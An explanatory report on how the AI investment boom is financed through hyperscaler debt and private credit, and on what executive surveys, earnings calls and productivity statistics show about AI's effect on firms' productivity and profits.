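
The five largest hyperscalers issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, enough to pay for about a third of their capex, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). They issued nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. If their capex reaches $800 billion for the year and less than half of that came in the first six months, the new debt equaled at least half of their capex in that period. Some of the borrowed money may have paid for other things or been held as cash.

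In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described the start of this change in *Financing the AI boom*. They noted that the same five companies had long paid for their investment out of operating cash flow and had much less debt than other American firms. They expected the companies to rely increasingly on bonds, leases and private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.

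Private credit to AI-related firms has grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit. The economists estimate that it could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. The average loan to an AI-related firm is $169 million, almost twice the average for other private loans. But the interest rates are nearly the same, at 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate for AI-related firms and 6.1 points for other borrowers.

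Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders or shareholders may be wrong, because those rates imply that AI firms are average risks while stock prices imply exceptional profits. Both prices could be right, though, if AI firms fail about as often as other borrowers and earn far more when they succeed. A lender gets the same interest whether the borrower does fairly well or extremely well, so it cares only about the chance of failure, while shareholders also care about how large a success might be. The two groups are also looking at different companies, since most borrowers of $169 million are much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

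The warning about hidden debt is stronger. Some deals, such as Meta's joint venture in Louisiana, keep debt off a company's balance sheet even though the company still has to make the payments.

Aldasoro and colleagues also thought that selling new shares might be too slow and expensive, but Alphabet has since raised $85 billion that way, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, over four times its cash deficit. Alphabet will need the money soon, because its plan for 2026 requires it to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, $20–30 billion more than its operating cash flow in the third.

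Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of future commitments, some due after 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is about six times its operating cash flow over the past year.

Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter through dividends and buybacks. But it has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion that quarter, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. They would become a serious burden if the hyperscalers cut their orders.

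### Gains on stakes in AI labs

Hyperscalers' net income can rise or fall with the value of their stakes in AI labs, even if nothing in their own business changes. Net income is therefore a poor measure of how AI affected their profits this year.

| Third quarter | Change in operating income from 2025 to 2026 | Change in net income from 2025 to 2026 | Effect of investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +$10.7 billion | −$0.5 billion | $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in 2025 |
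| Alphabet | +$9 billion | −$8.5 billion | $10.7 billion gain in 2025, $8.7 billion loss in 2026 |
| Microsoft | +$8 billion | +$8.9 billion | $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI in 2025, $0.2 billion gain in 2026 |

The investment effects are before tax for Amazon and Alphabet and after tax for Microsoft. Alphabet's figures cover all its shareholdings, so only part of the change comes from its stake in Anthropic.

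Amazon's quarterly net income was slightly lower than a year earlier, even though its operating income rose 61%. Microsoft's net income grew 32%, but only 18% excluding its stake in OpenAI. The stake also added to Microsoft's profit in a quarter when OpenAI lost more than $10 billion, so Microsoft's gains and losses on it are a poor measure of how OpenAI is doing.

Taxes can also distort the comparison. Meta's reported tax rates imply that its net income rose from about $3 billion to $10 billion even though its operating income fell by more than a third, because its tax rate had been 87% a year earlier.

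### AI suppliers' share of corporate profits

The five largest hyperscalers are projected to spend $800 billion on capex in 2026, equal to about 17% of total US corporate profits, which were running at roughly $4.8 trillion a year in the second quarter. Goldman Sachs's narrower figure for American AI investment, $581 billion, equals about 12%. Subtracting capex from profits would be a mistake, because depreciation has already been deducted from them.

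Nvidia's operating income is now $310 billion at an annual rate, or about 6% of total US corporate profits, which were roughly $5.0 trillion in the third quarter. Its quarterly operating income rose by $13.8 billion from the previous quarter, or $55 billion at an annual rate. That increase was equal to about 27% of the rise in all corporate profits, which BEA estimates at $206 billion at an annual rate. The comparison is approximate because BEA adjusts for the seasons and calculates depreciation differently.

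If the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, earned $600 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (a round assumption), Nvidia, AWS and Google Cloud added about 7.4 percentage points to its earnings growth. Nvidia's net income rose by $33.4 billion in the year to that quarter. AWS and Google Cloud added $13.9 billion of operating income, or about $11 billion after tax at 20%. The three businesses' share of the index's earnings growth depends on how fast the whole index grew.

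| Assumed growth in S&P 500 earnings | Increase in earnings | Share from Nvidia, AWS and Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $90 billion | 49% |
| 20% | $120 billion | 37% |
| 25% | $150 billion | 30% |

The share from all AI suppliers is probably higher, because the table leaves out Azure and some chipmakers, such as Broadcom and AMD. But some of the growth at AWS and Google Cloud had nothing to do with AI. A full count of AI's effect on earnings would also subtract what other companies spent on AI, including part of the rise in Meta's costs.

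Some of this profit growth is also a matter of timing. When a hyperscaler buys $100 of chips, Nvidia records its profit immediately, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over several years. With Nvidia's current margin and a five-year life, the purchase has these effects on the two companies' profits, before anyone pays to use the chips:

| | First year | Each of the next four years | Five-year total |
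|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's operating profit | +$67 | $0 | +$67 |
| Hyperscaler's depreciation | −$20 | −$20 | −$100 |
| Combined | +$47 | −$20 | −$33 |

Nvidia paid the $33 to its suppliers and staff. Combined profits rise by $47 in the first year even if the chips never earn anything, so a construction boom raises S&P 500 earnings before it is clear whether the investment was worthwhile.

The effect reverses when capex stops growing. Nvidia's profit would level off while the hyperscalers' depreciation continued to rise for several years. Total earnings would then fall unless revenue from AI customers grew fast enough to offset the added depreciation.

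## What executives report about AI's effect on their own firms

The profits of chipmakers and cloud providers will last only if the firms that pay for AI benefit from it. In late 2025, about nine in ten American executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the previous three years. Other surveys were more encouraging. In one from August 2026, 37% of respondents credited AI with some of their organization's operating profit, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Much of the gap is because the surveys asked about different things.

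### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The samples broadly match each country's mix of industries. The American and British teams recruit by telephone to confirm that respondents hold the jobs they claim, and do not pay them. Both practices help keep out impostors, who can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of executives.

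Executives reported how adopting AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years by choosing one of five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. They answered similar questions about employment and about the next three years.

| Effect of AI on the firm | United States | All four countries |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on productivity, past three years | 91% of firms | 89% of firms |
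| No effect on employment, past three years | 89% of firms | over 90% of firms |
| Average effect on productivity so far | +0.24% to +0.29% | +0.29% |
| Average effect on employment so far | −0.09% | about zero |
| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +2.25% | +1.4% |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −1.2% | −0.7% |

The averages are approximate because executives chose ranges, not numbers. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. Across the four countries, 25% of firms expect a small productivity gain and 12% a large one:

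25% × 2.5% + 12% × 7.5% ≈ 1.5%

Subtracting the losses that a few firms expect gives an overall figure of 1.4%. More than half of that comes from the 12% of firms that expect a large gain. If those firms expect an average gain of 15%, the overall figure rises to about 2.3%.

The averages for the past three years may be too low, because "no impact" counts as exactly zero. An executive would hardly notice a gain of 0.3%. But if every firm that answered "no impact" had gained that much, the average gain so far would nearly double.

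At a company with sales of $300,000 per employee, a 0.25% gain would add $750 in sales per employee a year. The Atlanta Fed's average for AI spending in 2025 was $1,358 per employee, so on these figures AI has not yet paid for itself at the average firm. A 2.25% gain would add $6,750. If headcount stayed the same, the company would have to keep about 31 cents of each extra dollar of sales to cover the $2,068 per employee that firms planned to spend in 2026.

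Expectations have risen, at least in Britain, where executives answered the same questions in early 2025 and again in the winter. The productivity gain they expected over three years rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the expected job loss from 0.8% to 1.4%. Barrero and colleagues report that American executives, answering a new question in March 2026, expected AI to reduce hiring over the next 12 months by 0.8% for workers with college degrees and by 1.1% for those without.

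### Output per worker and revenue per worker

At about the same time, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Most of the executives belong to a panel run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. The median firm has 118 employees and $46 million of revenue.

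The survey asked how AI had changed several outcomes over the past year, including output per worker, revenue and total employment. It therefore measures productivity in two ways. One is the CFO's direct answer about output per worker. The other comes from the answers about revenue and employment:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If a CFO thinks AI raised revenue by 3% and left employment unchanged, implied productivity growth is 3%.

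| Average effect attributed to AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Revenue per worker, as implied | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The same executives therefore report three times as much productivity growth in 2025 as their answers about revenue and employment imply. In Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026), between a quarter and half of the firms reported higher output per worker, but at most a quarter gave answers that implied higher revenue per worker.

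Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay. Firms are still experimenting and training staff, and better quality takes time to raise sales. They note that the gains reported for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026, as if revenue lagged by a year. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same CFOs, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up.

Some productivity gains may never lead to higher revenue. If an accounting department closes the monthly books in three days instead of five, its output per worker has gone up, but the company has nothing more to sell. The company benefits financially only if it needs fewer accountants or gives them other useful work.

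Revenue per worker also misses some savings. A company that cancels a $1 million contract with a translation agency because AI can do the work makes more profit, but its revenue and headcount stay the same. The measure can also overstate AI's benefit, because it doesn't subtract what the firm spends on AI. If a firm brings in an extra $500 of revenue per worker but spends $500 per worker on AI subscriptions, it looks more productive by this measure even though its profit hasn't changed.

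In the survey, implied productivity growth in 2025 was about 0.8 percentage points higher at firms that considered product development a very important reason to invest in AI, and higher by a similar amount at firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Firms that wanted to cut costs showed no clear gain. The difference is partly due to the measure, which depends on revenue. New products and customers bring in revenue, while lower costs usually don't.

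Firms that invested in AI in 2025 had implied productivity growth 1 percentage point higher than firms that didn't. Spending 10% more on AI was associated with only 0.01 points of extra growth. Like Ramp's data on hiring, these comparisons don't prove that AI caused the gains.

The CFOs expected AI to reduce American employment in 2026 by about 500,000 jobs, or less than 0.4%, with a margin of error of about 240,000 jobs. Firms with at least 500 employees expected a 0.7% cut, while smaller ones expected AI to add a few jobs. When asked which roles AI had replaced or would replace, half of the firms said none.

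### Surveys about profit

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents McKinsey's latest annual survey, published in August. Thirty-seven percent of respondents attributed at least some earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT, which is close to operating profit) to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share whose organizations were scaling up AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%.

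Only about 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey attributed at least 5% of their organization's EBIT to AI and also called its effect significant. Their organizations were more likely to redesign work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. Redesigning work may well help, but companies that can reorganize successfully are probably good at other things too, and McKinsey sells help with reorganizing.

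PwC's survey, published in January 2026, covers 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries. Thirty percent said AI had increased their revenue over the past year, and 26% said it had lowered their costs. Twelve percent reported both benefits, and 56% reported neither.

### MIT's 95%

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA, states in its summary that 95% of organizations were getting no return on generative AI. This is the best-known figure on failed AI projects, and news coverage often turned it into a claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

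The report's own numbers don't support that version. They concern tools built or bought for a specific business task. Of the organizations studied, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The success rate among organizations that ran a pilot was therefore

5% ÷ 20% = 25%

A failure rate of 75% is still high, but the other 80% of organizations never ran a pilot that could fail.

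The sample is also weak. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these is a random sample of firms, and 5% of 52 organizations is fewer than three.

The definition of success was strict and rather subjective. A tool counted if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool could fail this test if it saved only a little money or if its benefits took more than a few months to appear. A company that never measured the result would look the same as one that gained nothing. The 5% also leaves out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of the organizations had deployed. The report is reasonable evidence that companies struggled to get custom AI tools into regular use in early 2025, but the 95%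 is not a usable estimate of how often AI fails to benefit companies.

### Why the answers range from 5% to 80%

| Survey | What counted as a benefit | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2025 | A task-specific tool in use with a marked, sustained effect | 5% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | Higher sales per employee over three years | at most 9% |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied | Higher revenue per worker in 2025 | 10–25% |
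| Baslandze and colleagues, reported | Higher output per worker in 2025 | 25–50% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% |
| PwC | Higher revenue or lower costs in the past year | 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Higher productivity of the respondent | 80% |

McKinsey's 37% and 80% figures come from the same survey, so a difference in samples can't explain the gap. One question is about an individual and the other about a whole organization. Soto and colleagues explain how individual gains can fail to raise a company's output. If programmers write code 10% faster but the company can't test or approve it any faster, it releases no more software than before.

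The surveys also differ in how large an effect has to be before an executive would report it. A bank that saved $10,000 with a chatbot could truthfully tell McKinsey that AI had contributed to its profit, but would probably tell Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected its sales per employee.

The surveys also cover different firms. McKinsey reports that 54% of respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI, compared with a third at smaller ones and 44% overall. Those percentages imply that about half of its respondents work at the larger organizations, which are a tiny minority of all firms and adopted AI earlier than most.

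The survey date probably matters less. McKinsey's survey is the newest, but the share of organizations reporting some profit from AI was about the same in its 2025 survey.

### Many users, few hours

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary even more than estimates of its benefits. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 78% of American firms used AI in November 2025. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the share was 18% in December, up from 5% in February 2024.

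Part of the difference arises because the 18% figure weights every business equally, while the 78% figure gives more weight to firms with more employees, which are more likely to use AI. In February 2024, weighting the Census figures by employment raised the share using AI from 5% to 9%. The same ratio would raise 18% to about 32%, which still leaves most of the gap.

Differences between the questions probably account for much of the rest. The Census Bureau asks about use in the last two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing, and a firm counted as using AI if it ticked at least one. A list reminds people to include technologies they might not otherwise think of as AI.

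Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI. A company where one person drafts an occasional email with ChatGPT counts the same as one where agents write most of the code. Yotzov and colleagues also asked American executives how much they use AI themselves, and the average was 1.7 hours a week. A separate survey of about 3,000 American workers found an average of 1.8 hours.

That is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI lets people do 30% more in those hours, their total output rises by about 1.4%, or less if the extra work isn't useful to the firm. Such light use is therefore likely to have only small effects on productivity. This estimate could be too low for firms that run agents in the background, because employees reported only the time they spent actively using AI.

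Use of generative AI also varies a lot among people with the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that workers in many occupations use it, but that in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Much of the possible benefit may therefore depend on getting the rest to use it.

### Whether executives can know

Executives know their firm's sales and headcount, but to report AI's effect they have to estimate what those figures would have been without it. A retailer whose sales grew 4% after it installed an AI recommendation system can't easily separate the system's contribution from the effects of a competitor's closure or a good holiday season.

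Both research teams defend their data by showing that executives forecast ordinary business outcomes, such as sales, fairly accurately. Those checks are useful, but they don't test whether executives can tell how much of their sales came from AI. The forecasts are also more accurate on average across all firms than for individual firms. In one comparison by Yotzov and colleagues, each additional percentage point of expected sales growth was associated with only about half a point of actual growth.

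Forecasts about AI itself have a worse record so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce over the coming year, but a year later only about half that share reported a reduction. In 2026, 39% expect one. The American forecast of 2.25% higher productivity deserves similar caution, especially since Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity.

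Executives may also underestimate AI's past effect on productivity, because they don't see everything their staff do with it. American employees reported a more positive effect over the previous three years than executives did. But employees expected a future productivity gain of only 0.9%, and thought AI would increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Both groups have reasons to be biased, since executives have to justify the AI budget and employees would rather not think about losing their jobs.

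Payroll records suggest that surveys can miss real changes. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms, relative to its earlier path, was about 11% lower than at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers. Similar firms in the American CFO survey expected AI to add jobs.

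Denmark may be different, since American payment records from Ramp instead show faster hiring at firms that spent heavily on AI. But the Danish firms shrank by hiring less rather than by laying people off, and a manager who doesn't replace someone who has left may never think of it as an effect of AI.

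## What company accounts and productivity data show

Company accounts and productivity statistics do not yet show a clear gain from using AI. Only about 2% of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's effect on their earnings in the second quarter of 2026. US output per hour has grown faster since 2022, but several studies attribute most of the improvement to other causes. AI could still be bringing a modest, undetected benefit, because most firms spend so little on it that even a very good return would be hard to see in their accounts.

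### Numbers from earnings calls

Listed companies hold a call with investors after each quarter's results, and analysts search the transcripts for statements about AI. Goldman Sachs strategists count how many S&P 500 companies put a figure on AI's benefit in a specific use, such as coding or customer support, and how many put a figure on its benefit to earnings. The first row below comes from Fortune (2026) and the second from *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026).

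| Results for | Gave a figure for a specific use | Gave a figure for earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 10% | 1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11% | 2% |

In the second quarter, roughly 55 companies gave a figure for a specific use of AI and ten gave one for earnings. The shares of companies giving these figures barely changed in half a year, even though monthly AI spending per employee at the median firm in Ramp's payment records rose from $5 in January to $12 in July.

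The 55 companies did not do much better than the others. Their median earnings grew 17% in a year, compared with 14% for the rest, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026). (PYMNTS describes the 11% as a share of the 2%, which would be a single company. It is a share of the whole index.)

Goldman's strategists call this difference statistically insignificant, and a rough calculation shows why. If earnings growth varies between companies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between the median of 55 companies and the median of the rest. A real benefit of 3 points would be indistinguishable from chance in a sample this small.

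### How researchers read 490,000 transcripts

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) describes a much larger count, covering 490,000 calls by 5,198 American companies from 2000 through 2025. Three researchers pulled every sentence with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency," plus the sentences on either side. A language model then judged whether each passage was about the firm's productivity, whether it involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the change had already happened. This left about 911,000 sentences.

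AI came up in almost none of them before ChatGPT's launch and in about 15% by the end of 2025. But around 95% of the AI sentences were about future gains, compared with three-quarters of the others. At the end of 2025, then, the share of all productivity sentences that described a past or current effect of AI was about

15% × 5% = 0.75%

The tone was also unusually positive. Executives described productivity as rising in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the others.

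Managers have good reasons to sound optimistic on earnings calls. The investors listening own the company's shares, and much of a chief executive's pay usually depends on the share price. Managers can mention the projects that worked and leave out those that didn't. Auditors do not check remarks on a call as they check the accounts, and American law protects forecasts more than statements about past results, which may be one reason managers talk so much about the future.

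One of the researchers, Aakash Kalyani, argues that the optimism is sincere because firms are backing it with money. He and Huiyu Li found that by 2025, companies that spoke positively about AI had increased investment much faster than other listed companies. The largest technology firms account for much of that investment, though, so the finding is better evidence about companies that build AI than about those that buy it.

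### What a $100 million saving does to a margin

Even when a company reports a real saving, its profit margin may not rise. Suppose a retailer with $50 billion of sales announces that AI has cut its customer service costs by $100 million a year. The figures are invented, and each row adds one change to the row above.

| | Operating costs | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $47.50 billion | $2.50 billion | 5.00% |
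| AI saves $100 million | $47.40 billion | $2.60 billion | 5.20% |
| The AI costs $40 million | $47.44 billion | $2.56 billion | 5.12% |
| Pay rises by 3% on a $6 billion payroll | $47.62 billion | $2.38 billion | 4.76% |

The saving is only 0.2% of operating costs, and an ordinary pay rise more than cancels it. An investor who heard only the announcement would expect profit to rise by 4%. Because the pay rise outweighs the saving, an investor who looked only at the margin would conclude that AI had failed.

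The $100 million may also not be a cash saving, if the company calculated it by multiplying the hours AI saves by average pay and then kept the same staff. Savings on software are easier to verify. Starbucks, for example, is building its own AI tools to replace software it buys. The net saving would be the canceled licence fees minus the cost of building and running the replacement.

Torsten Slok of Apollo draws the much stronger conclusion that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to companies outside tech. He compares the "Magnificent 7," a group of very large technology companies, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising in the first group and flat in the second.

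Flat margins are weak evidence for that. Goldman estimates that S&P 500 companies spend less than 0.5% of their revenue on running AI models. A company that spends 0.5% loses half a percentage point of margin if it gets nothing back, and gains half a point if it gets back twice what it spent. Other factors move margins far more. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) shows that health care margins have halved since 2015, and AI can hardly be the main reason. Slok's data do rule out a payoff of several percentage points across the 493 companies, unless something else has offset it.

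### Strong firms adopt first

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't has a different problem, which is that the two groups may already have been growing at different rates. Suppose one retailer's sales grow by 8% a year and another's by 2% before either uses AI. The faster-growing one then buys AI tools, and both keep growing at the same rates as before. In a simple comparison, the gap of 6 percentage points would look like an effect of AI, although it was just as large before the retailer bought the tools.

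Comparing each firm's growth before and after adoption correctly gives zero here. But that method also fails if something else changes at the same time, such as a new chief executive who buys AI and closes unprofitable stores. Goldman's comparison of 17% with 14% doesn't correct for either problem. The studies that follow firms for longer, using Ramp's payment records and Danish payrolls, measure employment, which can rise or fall whether or not AI is profitable.

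Experiments avoid the problem by giving the tool to people chosen at random. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025), a review of early studies, reports an average gain of 17%. It also finds some evidence that experiments produce larger effects than studies of ordinary workplaces. That fits with Rinehart (2026), who told the US Senate that gains on single tasks do not automatically carry over to a firm, and that work quality can suffer on tasks the model handles badly.

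The 17% also applies only while people are using AI, which takes up about 4.5% of the average American worker's week, so total output would rise by about 0.8%. A one-time gain that small, spread over several years, would be very hard to find in a company's accounts even if all of it became profit.

### BEA's comparison of industries

Industry data cover far more output than a sample of firms. Highfill and Samuels at BEA divided 61 private industries into two groups by how many of their businesses used AI in 2022, then compared how growth in each group changed after 2021. The AI-intensive group was the top quarter of sectors: information, real estate and rental, professional services, management of companies, and education.

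The study measures productivity in two ways. Labor productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that labor, equipment and purchased inputs can't explain, so it rises when an industry gets more out of the same resources.

| Average annual growth | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
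| TFP | 0.75% | 2.01% | 0.47% | −0.41% |
| Labor productivity | 2.91% | 2.99% | 1.24% | 0.02% |

The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

TFP: (2.01 − 0.75) − (−0.41 − 0.47) ≈ 2.1 percentage points a year

Labor productivity: (2.99 − 2.91) − (0.02 − 1.24) = 1.3 percentage points a year

The TFP result is statistically strong, and the labor productivity result is weaker. Labor productivity growth barely rose in the AI-intensive industries, so nearly all of the 1.3 points comes from a slowdown in the other industries, as does about 40% of the TFP result. The method assumes that both groups would have slowed by the same amount without AI. That is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when restaurants and airlines were recovering from the pandemic and software companies mostly weren't.

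Almost half of the "after" period came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. A sector could reach the top group with just over 7% of its businesses using AI, and businesses that had only tested it counted as users. If the users produced 20% of an industry's output, their TFP would have had to grow almost 11 points a year faster to raise the industry's TFP growth by 2.1 points.

Highfill and Samuels then repeated the calculation with AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, which moved finance into the AI-intensive group and education out of it. The estimates fell to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.55 for labor productivity, and neither was statistically significant. For TFP, the margin of error runs from about −1 to +3 points, so the second result doesn't contradict the first. But an estimate that changes this much when two sectors switch groups is weak evidence. The economists describe their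 work as preliminary and could not separate industries that use AI from those that produce it.

In both versions, AI-intensive industries got less of their growth from additional labor than the comparison would predict. In the main version, they did not produce more than predicted, so their higher TFP came from using fewer inputs, especially purchased services. If that result holds up, it would look more like cost cutting than expansion.

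### What sped up American productivity

US labor productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. These figures come from CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The definition of labor productivity gives a simple way to look for the cause:

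labor productivity growth = output growth − growth in hours worked

Output growth barely changed between the two periods, while annual labor growth slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In accounting terms, that slowdown explains all of the improvement in productivity growth. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%.

AI could also produce this pattern, because a technology that replaces labor would let firms produce the same amount with fewer hours. Luck therefore compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of them predicted which industries slowed their growth in hours after 2022, or where productivity growth sped up. A better predictor was how many unneeded workers an industry had kept in 2020 and 2021. Luck concludes that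 firms were shedding these extra workers, which raises output per hour only once.

That explanation is plausible for 2022 through 2024, when the industry data end, but less useful for the period since. Anthropic's revenue was $0.39 billion in all of 2024 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so firms have bought most of their AI since 2024. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs now finds slower employment growth in the American non-manufacturing industries that use more AI. This is only a correlation, but it could mean that an effect has appeared since Luck's data ended.

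The San Francisco Fed publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that credits much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of workers and equipment. If some of that investment is in data centers, AI could be raising labor productivity through construction before it makes its customers more productive.

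Changes in who is working can also raise average productivity. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from farming and construction. Suppose five workers each produce $100 an hour and five each produce $20. Their average output is $60 an hour. If one of the $20 workers leaves, the average rises to about $64, although nobody has become more productive.

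The evidence that AI raises productivity is strongest in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data hosting. Since ChatGPT's launch, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Stephen Brown of Capital Economics made a similar point in Fortune (2026) about information and communication companies, whose output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell.

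But this sector also sells AI. If a cloud provider doubles its AI sales with the same staff, its output per hour rises even if none of its employees use AI. Soto and colleagues compared wider groups of industries and found that productivity grew faster where exposure to AI is high, but this gap predates generative AI and has not clearly widened.

Estimates of AI's total contribution vary:

- Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board consider it small so far and think most of the improvement in productivity predates the spread of generative AI.
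- Furman told Yicai in July 2026 that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. Over the same period productivity rose by roughly 14%.
- Earlier St. Louis Fed research, cited by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, put the gain from generative AI at 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024.

The last figure, 1.1%, covers both 2023 and 2024. Productivity grew 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, so the 1.1% would be more than a quarter of the combined growth, though Lichtenberg calls it modest by comparison. The figure is higher than Furman's, probably because it is based on the time workers say AI saves them, and not all of that time becomes extra output.

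Some economists are more hopeful. Alex Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official data, and now sees signs of AI in them (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). San Francisco Fed researchers, quoted by Fortune (2026), think a boom may already have begun and will "only become clear in retrospect," as in the mid-1990s. Luck objects that hours were still rising in the years before the 1990s boom. That difference is real, but one earlier boom is weak evidence of how the next would start.

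### Where the gains could go

AI could be making firms more productive without making them more profitable, in part because competition pushes prices down. Suppose an advertising agency charges $1,000 for a campaign that costs $900 to produce. AI cuts the cost to $600, but rival agencies use the same AI and the price falls to $667. The agency's margin is still 10%, but its profit per campaign has dropped from $100 to $67, and the client saves $333.

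Serdar Ozkan, another of the St. Louis Fed researchers, thinks such gains may also be missing from productivity data. Statisticians often estimate the output of services by dividing revenue by a price index. If the index doesn't include the price cut, the agency appears to have produced a third less, though it has made just as many campaigns.

Workers may also keep some of the gain. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early might check it more carefully, answer email or go home on time. The firm might benefit later if fewer people quit, but its output per worker would not rise that year.

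Adoption costs could absorb the rest. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and so far have only higher costs to show for it, most have not adopted it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. If that 10% gained 10%, a further 20% lost 3%, and the others saw no change, the average gain would be

10% × 10% − 20% × 3% = 0.4%

In that case the average would be small despite a few big successes, and it could rise quickly as more firms learned what the successful ones know. Costs might also be lower than they look, because about two-thirds of companies pay for AI with money from existing budgets, most often software and labor. A company that replaces $1 million of software with $1 million of AI has the same margin even if the new tools are better.

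Each explanation would leave different traces:

| If the gains are | Prices | Output per paid hour | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to customers | Fall fastest where firms use AI most | Rises, if price indexes are accurate | Fall along with prices |
| Staying with workers | Little change | Little change, though tasks take less time | Little change |
| Absorbed by adoption | Little change | Falls at first, then rises | Rise at first, then fall |
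| Not there | No change | No change | Rise by the price of the AI |

Margins could be flat in the first three cases, so better margin data would not settle the question. Researchers would need records that link a firm's AI payments to its prices, hours, output and other costs over several years. They would also need a fair comparison, which a bank with 500 branches could provide by giving an AI tool to 250 randomly chosen branches a year before the others.

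Highfill and Samuels recommend that the Census Bureau ask the same questions about AI every year and publish the answers for narrower industries. In the bureau's survey for 2022, almost a quarter of businesses did not know whether they used AI, nearly five times the share that said they used it.
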